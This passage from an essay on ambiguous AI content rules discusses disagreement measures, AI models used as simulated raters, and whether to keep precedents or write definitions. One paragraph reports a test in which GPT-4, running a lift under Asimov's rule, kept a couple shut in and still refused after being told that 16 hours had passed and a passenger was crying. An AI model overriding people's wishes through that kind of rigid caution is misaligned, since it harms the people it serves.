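The same total disagreement can arise in two ways. Suppose four reviewers consider the labelled parody of the mayor. If two are sure that the rule permits it and two are sure that it doesn't, the disagreement is 1, and all of it lies between the reviewers. If all four are undecided, the disagreement is also 1, but it lies within each of them. The formula separates these two parts, which is useful because they call for different remedies. In a 2023 study that Dong, Thorburn and colleagues cite, giving people more context reduced their individual uncertainty, and letting them deliberate reduced the disagreement between them. Using the same remedy for both tended to improve one and worsen the other. This fits the difference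 between questions about the case, which supply context, and questions about the word, which people may have to argue over.

The researchers tested the measure on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies, with 30 people rating each policy. When an AI model played the raters, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ones, so it could help an operator find its most ambiguous rules but couldn't replace its staff. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much less well. On a set of policies written to sound clear but divide people, or to sound unclear but produce agreement, the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the opposite order from the case-based measure, which suggests that an operator who asks a model whether a rule is clear may mostly learn whether it sounds clear.

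Operators might still prefer a loose rule because people with different views can all accept it. The researchers found that more ambiguous proposals didn't win broader support from opposing groups in online consultations in Taiwan and Austria. But they measured ambiguity there only with simulated raters, and a public vote differs from a company's internal policy, so the result doesn't rule out that a loose rule could help an operator's own staff agree.

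### Precedents or definitions?

The operator can keep its decisions as precedents instead of rewriting its rule. The American legal system does both. Legislatures and agencies clarify vague statutes, while judges are expected to follow earlier rulings, a doctrine called *stare decisis*. A precedent for the mayor's account might record that the account was a labelled parody, that it fooled 5 viewers in 100, that nobody lost money, and that the operator allowed it because viewers could tell who was speaking.

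Suppose an operator has allowed a parody of the mayor because viewers could tell who was speaking, and a pupil then asks for help with a labelled parody of his teacher. The operator's reason favours allowing it, since viewers could again tell who was speaking. If the operator had instead allowed the first parody because politicians must put up with satire, that reason would point towards refusing, because the teacher is a private person. Since "similar" is as vague as "harmful", an assistant given only the verdict has to guess which similarities matter.

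A precedent can also remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed. *Statutory Construction* describes a test in which GPT-4 had to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not let a human come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, and the model weighed confinement against infection and kept the doors shut. It still kept them shut when the researchers told it that 16 hours had passed and that one of the passengers was crying.

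With a definition, the assistant doesn't have to make this comparison of cases. Under "Labelled parodies are allowed", the mayor and the teacher get the same answer every time, and users can read the rule in advance. But the rule also settles the teacher's case even though nobody considered her. It leaves out the facts and reasons behind the original decision, so the assistant can't tell whether it was meant to cover her case. Precedents keep that information, but they build up into a file that users can't easily consult, and the rulings in it may contradict each other.

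There is little direct evidence on whether rulings on examples, given with reasons, work better than answers to general questions for clarifying "harmful". Results from the tutoring study by He, Zhou and colleagues slightly favoured the rulings, but the study didn't involve judging harm.

Before adopting a new definition, an operator can apply it to every case it has already decided and look at any decision that changes. The rule about songs would fail immediately, because it would rule out nearly every reply the operator had approved. When a more reasonable rule reverses an old decision, somebody has to decide whether the wording or the old decision was wrong. The check covers only the kinds of cases already decided, so an operator that has ruled only on mayors and senators would have to add a case about a teacher to see how the new definition applies to her.
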